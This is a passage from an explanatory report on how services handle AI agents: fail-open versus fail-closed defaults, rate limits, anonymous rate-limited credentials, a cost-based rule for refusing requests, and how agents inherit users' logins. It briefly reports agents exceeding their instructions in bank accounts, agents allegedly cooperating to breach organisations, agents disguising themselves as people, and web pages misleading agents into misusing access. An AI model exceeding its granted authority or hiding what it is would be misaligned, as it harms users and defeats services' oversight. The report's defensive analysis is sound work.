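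Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, a separate mistake caused another outage. Engineers switched off a tool for testing firewall rules, and code in the older proxy then looked for a result that no longer existed. Sites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled returned errors for around 25 minutes. This time the newer proxy did not have the bug.

Cloudflare (2025) responded by committing to "fail-open" error handling. If a configuration file was corrupt or too large, the system would log the error and either return to a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

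If Cloudflare's software lets a request through without scoring it, but the request still arrives marked 0, a site that blocks everything below 30 will refuse it. The site then fails closed even though the software failed open. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing such outages, proposed giving traffic "a passable classification" if the bot software failed. That would get people past the site's rules, but as with reCAPTCHA's fixed 0.9, the site's owner could not tell the substitute score from a real one unless it was marked.

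According to the plan, the software could also have contained the November fault earlier if the code that read the feature file had fallen back on settings Cloudflare had already checked. At worst, the bot model would have lost its most recent adjustments.

By 2026, Cloudflare's first step when a system could not read a new configuration was to reject it and keep using the last good one. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" in its report on the finished work. If no good configuration is available, the system fails open or closed, depending on whether Cloudflare's engineers judged reduced service better than none for that product. Bot Management fails open. Cloudflare also now releases most configuration changes gradually, so a bad feature file should affect only a small share of traffic before the system withdraws it. The report describes what would happen if the November fault came back, which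 is weaker evidence than a real failure that the new design had contained.

Failing stale suits a bot model because a slightly old model still produces real scores. It might miss a bot that was new that morning, but it would recognise most others. Outdated credential data is more dangerous. A bank that relied on yesterday's list of valid keys could accept one that a customer had cancelled overnight. This risk helps explain why the OpenID Foundation rejects silent fallback on saved keys.

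A bank can hold the $400 payment for lack of a bot score only if its payment system can detect that the score is missing. The system can do this when it receives an explicit error or a 0 that the bank's rules treat separately. If it receives a substitute score that looks like a pass, the payment will go through.

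## How do rate limits treat a requester of unknown kind?

A rate limiter treats people and AI agents alike, so it works even when a service has no reliable bot score. It needs something to count requests against, such as a network address or an account, and that choice determines whether a customer with 20 agents counts as one requester or 20. If the counter breaks, rate limiters usually fail open.

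### The token bucket

A common way to count requests is the token bucket, whose "tokens" are units in a counter, not access tokens. Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* describes how the payments company Stripe uses it. Every user has a bucket of tokens. Each request removes one, and Stripe adds new ones at a steady rate. Stripe refuses a user's requests while the bucket is empty.

Suppose a bucket holds 60 tokens and refills at one a second, and each request uses one token. A person who clicks ten times a minute uses a token every six seconds, and it is replaced before the next click, so the bucket never falls below 59. An agent that sends five requests a second drains the bucket by four tokens a second. After 15 seconds and 75 requests the bucket is empty, and from then on only one request in five gets through. Anyone can get at most 60 + *t* requests through in *t* seconds, or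 60 a minute in steady use.

Suppose one customer runs 20 agent sessions. Together they can send 1,200 requests a minute in steady use if each session has its own bucket, but only 60 if they share a single account bucket with the customer. In the shared case, if each agent tries one request a second, 20 requests compete for every new token, and roughly 19 in 20 of the customer's own clicks will fail.

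An agent that works at a human pace never reaches the rate limit. Rate limits restrict the number of requests, so they offer little protection against a single harmful one.

### What the service counts against

Each choice groups some requesters who should be separate and splits others who should count as one.

| Counted against | Wrongly grouped | Wrongly split |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | People behind a shared address, or users of one cloud agent platform | One scraper using many home connections |
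| Session | A person and an agent in the same browser | One customer running 20 agent sessions |
| Account | A customer and all of that customer's agents | One person with several accounts |
| Key issued to a program | Everyone who uses an app that has one key | One developer with several keys |

Before login, a service often has little besides the network address to identify a requester. Internet providers that are short of addresses use carrier-grade NAT to put many customers behind one, so a single address can represent hundreds or thousands of people. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, trained a classifier to find these shared addresses in Cloudflare's traffic. Cloudflare's customers rate limited them three times as often as other addresses, although traffic from the shared addresses looked no more automated. The median share of requests that Cloudflare labelled as coming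 from bots was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for others, and the means were 7% and 13.1%. Africa has both heavy use of carrier-grade NAT and the most users per address, so these limits probably hinder people there more than in Europe or North America.

A service that recognises a shared address can raise its rate limit. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a site that allows each client ten requests a second and a shared address 100. This is about right if ten people share the address. If a thousand active users share it, each gets one request every ten seconds. If a scraper is the only active client, it gets all 100 requests a second.

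Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) predicts that agents running in the cloud will concentrate more traffic on fewer IP addresses, from identical software and hardware. A site that blocks the source of an attack could then shut out every honest user of the same agent platform.

For logged-in customers, rate limits usually work best when applied per account, because opening new sessions doesn't allow a customer more requests. Per-account limits work badly on the login page, where a thief with a long list of stolen passwords may try each account only once and never reach the limit on any of them.

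### When the counter is unreachable

A service that runs on many machines can let each machine keep its own count of requests, or have them all query a shared counter. The documentation for Contour, a tool that configures the Envoy proxy, calls these local and global rate limiting. Only global rate limiting depends on a connection to another server, and that connection can fail.

Envoy's authorization filter refuses requests when its server is down. Its rate-limit filter instead waits 20 milliseconds for the rate-limit server and then lets the request through, unless the operator has set `failure_mode_deny` to `true`, according to Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)*. Envoy's *Rate limit* lists a statistic that counts the requests let through this way by a related filter for network connections.

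Tarjan explains this default by the purpose of Stripe's limits, which is to keep the service available when, for example, one user's script gets out of hand. A limiter that refused everybody whenever it broke would cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. Tarjan therefore advises catching errors at every level, so that requests still go through if the limiter has a bug or if Redis, the data store that holds the counts, goes down. If the limiter wrongly refuses people, engineers can turn it off with a manual switch. Losing Redis was a realistic worry. *Scaling a High-traffic Rate Limiting Stack with Redis Cluster* recounts that Stripe's limiters long ran on one very busy Redis server with standby copies.

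Authorization differs from rate limiting because failing open can give people access they were never entitled to. A request that gets past a broken rate limiter has normally already passed authentication and authorization, and one extra request does little harm while the servers have spare capacity.

This reasoning does not hold when the limit is itself a security control. Cloudflare notes that limits on a login page help stop thieves from trying stolen passwords. At that point, the requester has not yet been authorized. Suppose a bank sends a six-digit code that is valid for ten minutes and uses the 60-token bucket to limit guesses. A thief's program gets at most 660 guesses at a million possible codes (a real bank should allow far fewer), so its chance of success is about 0.07%. If the limiter fails open and the program makes 1,000 guesses a second, the chance rises to 60%.

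An agent in a customer's session passes authentication and authorization because the customer does, so the rate limit may be the only check that would slow it down if it got stuck in a loop of orders or transfers. An operator who chose to fail open with servers in mind may not have considered this risk.

Envoy also lets operators refuse only a percentage of requests during a failure, and its documentation uses 50% as an example. This would be a poor compromise for the six-digit code, because the thief could still make 500 guesses a second, while a customer whose login takes ten requests would have about one chance in a thousand of finishing without a refusal. The database company Percona recommends a better fallback, in which each machine applies a local limit. Percona calls this failing open, although the machines still refuse requests above their own limits. With ten machines that each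 apply the 60-token bucket, the thief's chance rises to about 0.7% rather than 60%.

### Prices and budgets

A service can also charge for each request. Cloudflare has opened a waiting list for a "Monetization Gateway", which would let its customers charge for any web page, dataset or software tool. At a tenth of a cent a page, someone who reads 30 pages pays three cents, and a scraper that copies a million pays $1,000. The site doesn't need to know which is human. The price won't deter anyone who expects to gain more than it costs, or who is spending somebody else's money.

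A budget caps the possible loss instead of the number of requests. If a bank lets an account send at most $500 a day, the customer and all 20 agents share that $500, and the plumber's $400 uses up most of it. The bank then knows that the account can't lose more than $500 in a day, whoever sends the payments.

Stripe also prioritizes requests by what they are for, whether they come from a person or an agent. It reserves some capacity for critical requests, such as creating a charge, and rejects less urgent ones, such as listing past charges, when capacity runs short.

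### Anonymous rate-limited credentials

Request budgets need an account, which many websites don't ask for. These sites could still limit each visitor if visitors presented proof of an unused allowance. Privacy Pass, a protocol from 2018, provides this proof without identifying the visitor.

In Cloudflare's example, each user of an AI platform gets 100 access tokens an hour, each good for one request. After a user logs in, the platform lets the user's software ask an issuer for tokens. The software picks a random number *k*, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs it without learning *k*. The software then removes the disguise to get a valid signature on *k*.

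One way to do this uses RSA signatures. The issuer has a public exponent *e* and a secret exponent *d*, and raising a number to one power undoes raising it to the other. This description omits some padding, and all arithmetic is modulo a large public number. The software picks a second random number *r* and sends *k*·*r*^*e* to the issuer, which raises it to the power *d* and returns *k*^*d*·*r*. The software then divides by *r* to get *k*^*d*, the signature on *k*.

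To make a request, the software sends *k* and the signature. The website checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used *k* before. Because the issuer never saw *k*, it can't match the request to a user, even if it compares records with the website.

Cloudflare reported in April 2026 that Privacy Pass had reached billions of tokens a day on its network, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Mozilla (2026) lists Apple, Chrome and the search company Kagi among its adopters. These deployments show that the cryptography works at scale. They are weaker evidence that Privacy Pass would work on the open web because, as Mozilla points out, they rely partly on a few parties having agreed in advance who would issue and accept tokens.

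Plain tokens also have a practical weakness. If a client with 100 tokens starts to misbehave after the second, nobody can cancel the other 98 individually. Two proposed successors replace the bundle of tokens with one reusable credential:

- Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify ARC, a credential that the holder can present a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the presentations.
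- Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a hidden counter. The holder proves that enough credit remains without revealing how much, and the server deducts a charge and issues a fresh credential. It can charge more for suspicious requests, or cut the holder off by issuing nothing.

An ACT credential also works for only one request at a time, so 20 agent sessions that shared one would have to take turns.

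Cloudflare measured how much computing time these schemes take. Issuing one ARC credential good for 1,000 requests took the server 1.35 milliseconds, while issuing 1,000 single-use tokens of the faster kind took 99. Checking took longer with ARC, at 0.74 milliseconds per request compared with 0.057 per token. Issuing and checking for all 1,000 requests would take the server about 740 milliseconds with ARC and 156 with tokens. ACT took even longer to check, at about 1.8 milliseconds per request. These timings don't measure how well the limits resist evasion.

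The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group stopped because it could not find an attractive version that would keep requests unlinkable against quantum computers.

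The main effort is now Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, which Cloudflare and several browser makers announced in June 2026. Mozilla argues that a limit works only if it is tied to something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing, because otherwise an attacker can create new identities. A site that knows a user in one of these ways acts as an "anchor" and gives the user's browser an endorsement. When the user visits an unfamiliar site, the browser trades the endorsement for a credential with a hidden counter. The "moderator" that issues the credential, often the site itself, learns only that the endorsement came from one of the anchors it trusts. The moderator can then raise or lower the allowance as the user browses.

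*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a draft of the design behind PACT, acknowledges that when an agent carries its user's credential, the site cannot tell from the credential which of them is acting. If the agent breaks the rules, the user loses standing. Agent companies could instead run their own anchors, and sites could decide whether to accept them.

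Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT was not yet live on 31 July 2026. Its limits therefore had no record of use against real agents.

### Who issues the credentials

The main objection to these credentials is that whoever issues them becomes the new gatekeeper. People qualify for Apple's Private Access Tokens, a version of Privacy Pass in use since 2022, by having Apple hardware. Mozilla objects that if such tokens spread, access to the web would depend on buying an expensive device from one of a few manufacturers. Cloudflare similarly worries that its own planned system, built to prove that someone is within a rate limit, could later be used to require proof of an approved device. It says the work should stop unless anyone can still build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and reach the web.

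PACT lets each site choose its moderator and each moderator choose its anchors, but the design still favors a short list of anchors. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply the same design to bots in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* and concede that it is simplest with few anchors, because a bot then needs few credentials. Hiding the anchor's identity protects users but makes it hard for a site to discover that a new anchor is vouching for abusers, so a cautious site will stick to well-known ones. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would score each anchor without exposing its users, but has not yet worked out many of the details.

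Visitors with no endorsement would fall back on CAPTCHAs or on creating an account, so they would be no worse off than today as long as sites keep those options usable. But AI models already solve many CAPTCHAs, and once most visitors carry a credential, a site has good reason to distrust those who don't. Sites could each tighten their rules a little for these reasons until the credential became compulsory in practice, even though nobody had decided that it should be.

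## Which default does less harm?

A site that tightens its rules against visitors without a credential stops more unauthorised agents but also turns away more honest people. Whether it does more harm to admit an unauthorised agent or turn away an honest person depends mainly on what the requester is trying to do. Failing open is usually better for actions that can do little damage, such as reading a balance. Failing closed is better for large payments, although a further check is often better than either.

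### The decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that a requester is an agent its user did not authorise, *A* the harm of wrongly admitting it, and *B* the harm of wrongly refusing a legitimate requester. In this simple version, correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank admits the requester, the expected harm is *pA*. If it refuses, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*B*, because a refusal does harm only when the requester was legitimate. Refusing is therefore better when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*. Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*A* + *B*) > *B*, so the bank should refuse when

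*p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

If wrongly admitting an agent and wrongly refusing a customer are equally harmful, refusing does less expected harm when the user is more than 50% likely to be an agent. If wrongly admitting an agent is 99 times as harmful as wrongly refusing a customer, that threshold falls to 1%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general form of the rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys a customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse the plumber's $400 payment if the chance of fraud is above 6.25%, so it would refuse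 some payments that are more than 90% likely to be legitimate.

A bank can't use a bot score directly as *p*, because the score doesn't measure authorisation. Even a detector trained to recognise unauthorised agents gives probabilities that depend on how common those agents were in its training data. Elkan derives a correction for this. Suppose half of the training sessions were unauthorised, and the detector gives a new session a 90% chance of being unauthorised. If only 2% of the bank's real sessions are unauthorised, the corrected probability is about 16%.

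### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A bank has a million sessions a day, and agents the customer did not authorise run 2% of them, or 20,000. A detector catches 90% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. It therefore flags 27,800 sessions, of which 9,800 (35%) are legitimate, and misses 2,000 agents among the 972,200 sessions it does not flag. So *p* is about 65% for a flagged session and 0.21% for an unflagged one.

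| Action | *A* | *B* | Refuse if *p* is above | Flagged (65%) | Unflagged (0.21%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a balance | $1 | $2 | 67% | Admit | Admit |
| Pay a plumber $400 | $400 | $5 | 1.2% | Refuse | Admit |
| Transfer $5,000 | $5,000 | $5 | 0.1% | Refuse | Check further |

Even flagged sessions should be allowed to read a balance, though the margin is small. If all of them tried, admitting them would do $18,000 of harm and refusing them $19,600. For the $5,000 transfer, even unflagged sessions are too risky to admit without a further check. If each made one such transfer, admitting them would cost $10 million and refusing them about $4.9 million. But no bank would turn away 970,200 honest customers to stop 2,000 agents, so the bank needs a check that does those customers less harm than a refusal.

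The action matters more here than the detector's result. Without a detector, *p* would be 2% for every session, and the bank would still let everyone see their balances and let nobody transfer $5,000 unchecked. The detector changes the decision only if a wrong admission does between about 0.5 and 485 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The plumber's payment, at 80 times, is in this range.

The results also depend on how common unauthorised agents are, which a bank can't easily measure if it can't recognise them. If they ran 0.02% of sessions instead of 2%, only 1.8% of the flagged sessions would be unauthorised, and unflagged sessions could transfer $5,000 without a further check. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes a similar calculation for a computer network with a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by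 intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless entry in 100,000. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore a detector that did much worse.

The example uses one value of *p* for all three actions. In practice, an unauthorised agent is probably more interested in moving money than in reading a balance, so *p* should be higher for transfers.

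### Attackers can cause the failure

If the detector breaks down, the bank can rely only on the 2% figure. If all million sessions are balance checks, failing open does $20,000 of harm and failing closed does nearly $2 million. If they are all $5,000 transfers, failing open costs $100 million and failing closed costs $4.9 million.

But the 2% holds only if the detector fails by accident. Suppose it fails by chance in one session in a thousand, and half of the unauthorised agents know how to make it fail. In a million sessions, it would then fail in about 980 legitimate ones and 10,000 unauthorised ones. After a failure, *p* would be 91%, which is too high to allow even reading a balance.

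Web browsers have had this problem with certificates, the signed digital documents they use to confirm that they have reached the right website. If someone steals a site's secret key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it, and browsers can check with the issuer's server for revocations. Sometimes they get no response, for instance because a hotel's Wi-Fi blocks traffic until the guest logs in. Browsers generally accepted the certificate anyway.

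An attacker who can intercept a victim's connection to a website can usually also block the browser from asking the certificate's issuer whether it has been revoked. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because they worked 99% of the time but not during an attack.

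Langley did not want browsers to fail closed either. According to ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), an attacker could then take down large numbers of websites by overloading one issuer's server. Ordinary faults would have had the same effect, and agwa.name's *google ocsp is down* describes an outage of the server Google ran to answer revocation checks. Edge, Safari and Firefox did query such servers, but they allowed the connection if they got no proper reply.

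An attacker can break a check to get in if the service fails open, or to shut everyone else out if it fails closed. Chrome avoided much of this problem by fetching a list of important certificate revocations in advance. An attacker then had to block every update to the list from the moment of the revocation, rather than a single check during the attack.

Langley still saw a use for lenient checks on signed programs that arrive by email, because someone who can send an email usually can't block the recipient's traffic. Failing open is therefore less dangerous when the attacker can't interfere with the check. Outsiders can't easily interfere with a bank's fraud-screening server, but a script that records pointer movements runs in the requester's own browser, where an agent might be able to block it. If the script sends nothing, the bank has more reason for suspicion than if its own server breaks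 down, although a customer's ad blocker might also have stopped the script.

Attackers can also lower *p* while the check is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that behavioural evidence of trustworthiness builds up only over many interactions and that an adversary can easily manipulate it. For example, an agent might read balances for a month before trying a transfer.

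### Speed and permanent harm

The rule applies to one decision at a time, but an agent can repeat an action that works. If a wrongly admitted agent makes 20 transfers before anyone notices, *A* is 20 times as large as the bank assumed. An agent can also keep trying after a refusal. If the detector has a 90% chance of catching the agent each time and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries 22 times has a 90% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that looks suspicious once will probably look suspicious again.

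Criminals already seem to use agents at scale. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance research note about three open-source agents that allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of those organisations. This supports a higher value of *A* for systems that hold card data, but it doesn't show how often such agents use a customer's own login.

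Wrong refusals can also multiply. If the bank's detector misclassifies one popular agent as a thief's tool, the bank will refuse every customer who uses that agent, perhaps within the same hour.

A thousand losses of $5 and one loss of $5,000 also count equally in expected harm, although the single loss could leave a customer unable to pay the rent. A bank can allow for this by setting *A* above the sum at stake, especially for payments it can't recall. Most refused customers can try again tomorrow, but a refusal can also do permanent harm, for example by making someone miss a deadline to pay for medical treatment.

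### Who gets refused

The detector's errors may affect the same people every time. Suppose 1% of the legitimate sessions in the invented example belong to people whose assistive software clicks and types for them, and the detector flags half of those sessions. These customers would account for 4,900 of the 9,800 wrongly flagged sessions. The detector's overall error rate would still be 1%, but its error rate for these customers would be 50%.

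*B* may also be higher for these customers. Someone who can't use a mouse may find it hard to solve a visual puzzle or travel to a branch, so a refusal that causes another customer $5 worth of inconvenience could cut this person off from the account. People with unusual browsers can have similar problems, because a detector's training data may include few examples of their software. No published study appears to have measured how often either group is refused. A bank could find out by comparing its error rates across groups and asking refused customers what software they were using.

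Bot checks have reportedly caught legitimate agents by accident. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that websites sometimes mistake agents for scrapers. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that article, gives the example of Meta's personal agent, Muse, which ran into bot checks at Walmart, a Meta partner, although the checks were not designed to block it.

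### Refusing honest agents rewards disguise

If a service refuses every agent that identifies itself, an agent is more likely to get in if it doesn't identify itself. Manus, the only agent that Cloudflare blocked in Wang and colleagues' test, may be an example.

The detector would also become less useful if authorised agents posed as people. Suppose the bank in the invented example starts refusing agents that declare themselves, and authorised agents then run another 10,000 sessions a day in disguise. If the detector flags 90% of these, the total number of flagged sessions rises to 36,800 without the bank catching any more thieves. Only 49% of the flagged sessions would be unauthorised, so most flags would be wrong.

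The incentive to disguise agents became stronger in 2026. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge, lists Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab among the companies that block agents. However, a large company may have too much to lose from disguise. After Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, Meta made agreements with other retailers, including Walmart and Best Buy. Small developers and people who build their own agents have less to lose, but there seem to be no figures on how many of them disguise their agents.

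### The arguments for each default

Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, is a prominent advocate of refusing access. On an earnings call in October 2026, as Hong reports, he said letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". His chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks some services that use customers' shared logins to let agents move money. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) also cites an Axios report that large US banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, some of which had apparently gone beyond their instructions. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

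JPMorgan's position fits the decision rule for large transfers, because the potential loss is high and customers can still log in and pay by hand if the bank refuses their agent. The case for refusing an agent is weaker when it only wants to read a balance, and the bank does support customer-authorised data sharing through other channels. The policy covers only the agents that the bank detects.

Like Zafar and colleagues, former US cyber policy official Devin Lynch argues in CyberScoop's *Everyone’s building AI agents* that AI has made impersonation easy. Lynch therefore wants organisations to verify identity at every action as well as at login, but concedes that customers may give up at each extra check.

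Failing closed is technically practical. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a system that approves or denies each action an agent wants to take. If Oathpost can't save a record of its decision, it returns an error, and a setting in the agent's software determines whether the action goes ahead. Shaw crashed three of the system's components in turn during tests with 17,810 actions. Agents set to enforce their rules and fail closed never acted without a recorded approval. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and on one laptop the system could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation. These figures don't measure the harm that refusals do to users. Oathpost fails open by default, letting the action run and saving a note that nobody approved it.

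The argument for admitting unidentified requesters starts from the fact that most requesters are legitimate. Neely (2026) reports in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* that Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing that a company that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. Meta sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but turning away legitimate customers does real harm. The harm is greatest when a check breaks and a service that fails closed refuses everyone at once, as some sites did in the Cloudflare outage. Langley objected to strict certificate checks on the same basis, while recognizing the weaknesses of lenient ones. These arguments are convincing for actions with a low *A*, but they don't justify letting an unidentified requester make a $5,000 transfer.

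The two sides may also be counting different people's losses. JPMorgan's executives said that customers could be liable for what an agent does with their login. If the customer bears the loss, *A* falls for the bank but not for the customer. A bank that counts only its own lost business will also underestimate *B* for a customer who can't pay a bill. The default that does the least harm to the bank can therefore be the wrong one for its customers.

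### Delay, read-only access and step-up checks

A bank can often do better than either default by changing *A* or *B*.

Delay reduces *A* by giving someone time to notice a bad payment. If the bank holds each $5,000 transfer for a day and customers catch nine in ten bad ones, *A* falls to $500 and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. Unflagged sessions can then make the transfer without another check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* likewise proposes "waiting-time policies" for systems whose alarms are mostly false, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A one-day hold does little harm to someone paying next week's rent, but it would stop someone from buying a train ticket for this evening.

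Read-only access reduces *A* further, from $5,000 to $1, the harm from exposing an account balance. It also reduces *B*, because a legitimate agent can still do part of its job. EconoTimes reports that some banks allow or are considering such access. According to Hong, the German bank Scalable Capital began allowing more than this in August 2026. It lets AI assistants set up trades that the user must approve, but they can't make payments or withdraw money. Agents can also restrict themselves. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests, counts it as safe when an agent with an ambiguous or irreversible task narrows the task, only looks at data, or asks the user. A bank can't rely on this if it doesn't know which agent it is dealing with.

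A step-up check reduces *B*, because a legitimate customer loses a few seconds instead of the payment. Suppose confirming a transfer on the phone takes 20 cents' worth of a customer's time and stops 95% of unauthorised agents. For an unflagged session requesting a $5,000 transfer, the expected harm is $10.29 if the bank admits it, $4.99 if it refuses, and about 71 cents if it asks for confirmation. For a flagged session, refusing is still much better. The expected harm is $1.76, compared with about $162 for the step-up check, because the 5% of unauthorised agents that pass the check would each take $5,000.

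The 95% figure is also invented, and the real one would be lower for agents with access to the customer's messages. A customer who has to confirm every small payment may start approving them without reading, so a bank will probably stop more bad transfers if it asks for confirmation only on large ones.

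## How does an AI agent come to hold a person's permissions?

An AI agent usually gets a person's permissions by using something that already grants them, such as a logged-in browser, a password, a key on a developer's computer, or an account or token that a company supplies. The service's records then typically name the person, not the agent. This approach is common because it works with existing systems. But the service can't limit, stop or trace the agent separately from the person, and a web page that misleads the agent can use all of the person's access against them.

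### Four routes

The simplest way for an AI agent to get a person's permissions is to work in a browser where the person has already logged in. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, the product page for a browser extension, Claude clicks, types and fills in forms on sites where the user is signed in. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar extension that can use an existing Chrome session. When the agent acts, the service records the customer's account, session and usual computer.

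An agent can also copy logins into its own browser. Anthropic offers a built-in browser that imports cookies from the user's browser site by site, with every listed site selected by default. A user who doesn't deselect any sites gives the agent all the listed logins, including ones it doesn't need for any task. The service then receives the user's existing cookie from a second browser, and can detect the change only by comparing the two browsers.

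On the second route, the user hands over a password, although newer products hide it from the AI model. To sign in through ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on remote machines, the user types a username and password into a secure form that sends them straight to the browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The model never sees them, but it can use the signed-in session for this and later tasks until the session expires. Once the user approves, the password manager 1Password can likewise fill in a password and a one-time code for Claude without Claude seeing them. Both designs stop the model from leaking the password but don't reduce what the agent can do after login.

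The service records a new login with the right password, and perhaps the right one-time code. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that some sites blocked the login. Apple's dashboard for affiliate links required a CAPTCHA, which the reviewer solved by hand before the agent collected the data.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its requests, so a site can check the signatures to confirm that ChatGPT sent them. Without this check, the site sees only the customer's login.

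The third way an agent gets a person's permissions is by running in a developer's terminal, the window where developers type commands. Like any program, the agent normally gets the rights of whoever starts it. Developers also often keep keys to databases and cloud platforms in environment variables, which are named values that the terminal passes to the programs it starts. The agent can read and use those keys. The cloud platform records the key and its owner, so a command the agent chose looks like one the developer typed.

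The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Its *Security Best Practices* warns that tool servers on a user's own machine run with the same privileges as the software that launched them. It recommends running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that starts with few permissions.

In the fourth route, a company supplies the access, and it may do so by giving the agent a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. If many employees use the agent, the records show the same account for all of them and don't show which employee was using it. In SC Media's *Your AI agent can’t be authenticated by a password reset email*, Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells login software, describes service accounts with administrator rights where nobody can tell which actions the agent took for a user and which it took by itself.

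Alternatively, the company's software may pass a user's token along unchanged, as when an MCP server receives a token from an employee's app and forwards it to the customer database. The database's log may then show the request as coming from somewhere other than the MCP server. Rate limits that depend on a token's intended recipient may also stop working. MCP forbids this and requires its servers to reject tokens that were not issued for them.

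### Two log entries for one purchase

On most of these routes, the agent impersonates its user. Delegation, with a separate grant for the agent, would change what the service records.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a $180 printer from an office-supplies shop. The shop's log might contain either of these two entries, both invented for this example.

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
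|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:07 | 10:14:07 |
| Action | Buy printer, $180 | Buy printer, $180 |
| Customer | 4471 | 4471 |
| Acting for the customer | No such field | Agent 82 |
| Authority | Login at 10:02 | Grant 19: office supplies, up to $200 |

Under delegation, the shop can limit the agent's spending to $200 and the customer's to $5,000. Under impersonation it can't, because nothing in the request shows which limit applies. It could lower the limit for the whole account, but then the customer couldn't buy a $900 desk. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for trading one token for another, allows for impersonation with a token of narrow scope, short life or single use. That makes a separate limit possible, but only if somebody issues a separate token, which doesn't happen when the agent uses the customer's cookie or password.

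Impersonation also makes the agent harder to stop. The shop has to end the session the agent shares with the customer, which logs the customer out too, whereas under delegation it can cancel the agent's grant and leave the customer logged in. A cloud browser is a partial exception because it has its own session, which the customer can end separately if the shop lists open sessions.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 49% of organisations said they cut off an agent by disabling the identity it uses. This also stops an employee from working if the identity is theirs, or stops every other program that relies on it if it is a shared service account.

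The customer may later deny having ordered the printer. The delegation entry identifies one agent and one grant, while the impersonation entry identifies a login. Neither entry shows what the customer told the agent to buy. The conversation with the agent may be better evidence, and Claude in Chrome saves each conversation to the user's history, but the shop can't access it.

### The confused deputy

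Separate log entries show who acted, but they don't ensure that an agent uses its permissions for the right purpose. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a version of this problem in a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that kept statistics in a system directory, where the operating system had given it permission to write files. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same system directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

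The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence the system gave it. It needed the user's authority for the debugging output and the system's for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

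Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also gives the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it, and so could not give one to the compiler.

UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture slides blame the compiler's "ambient authority", meaning rights that apply simply because a program holds them, whether or not the task needs them. A logged-in browser gives an agent a great deal of ambient authority. An agent that is only comparing printer prices could also send the user's email or change settings in an employer's admin console, because the browser supplies the right cookie for any page the agent opens.

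A company agent with a broad service account closely resembles Hardy's compiler. If an intern asks the agent for the sales team's salaries, the personnel system checks whether the agent's account may read them. The account has that permission, so the intern gets the salaries unless the company has added a check on who is asking.

### Why untrusted text makes it worse
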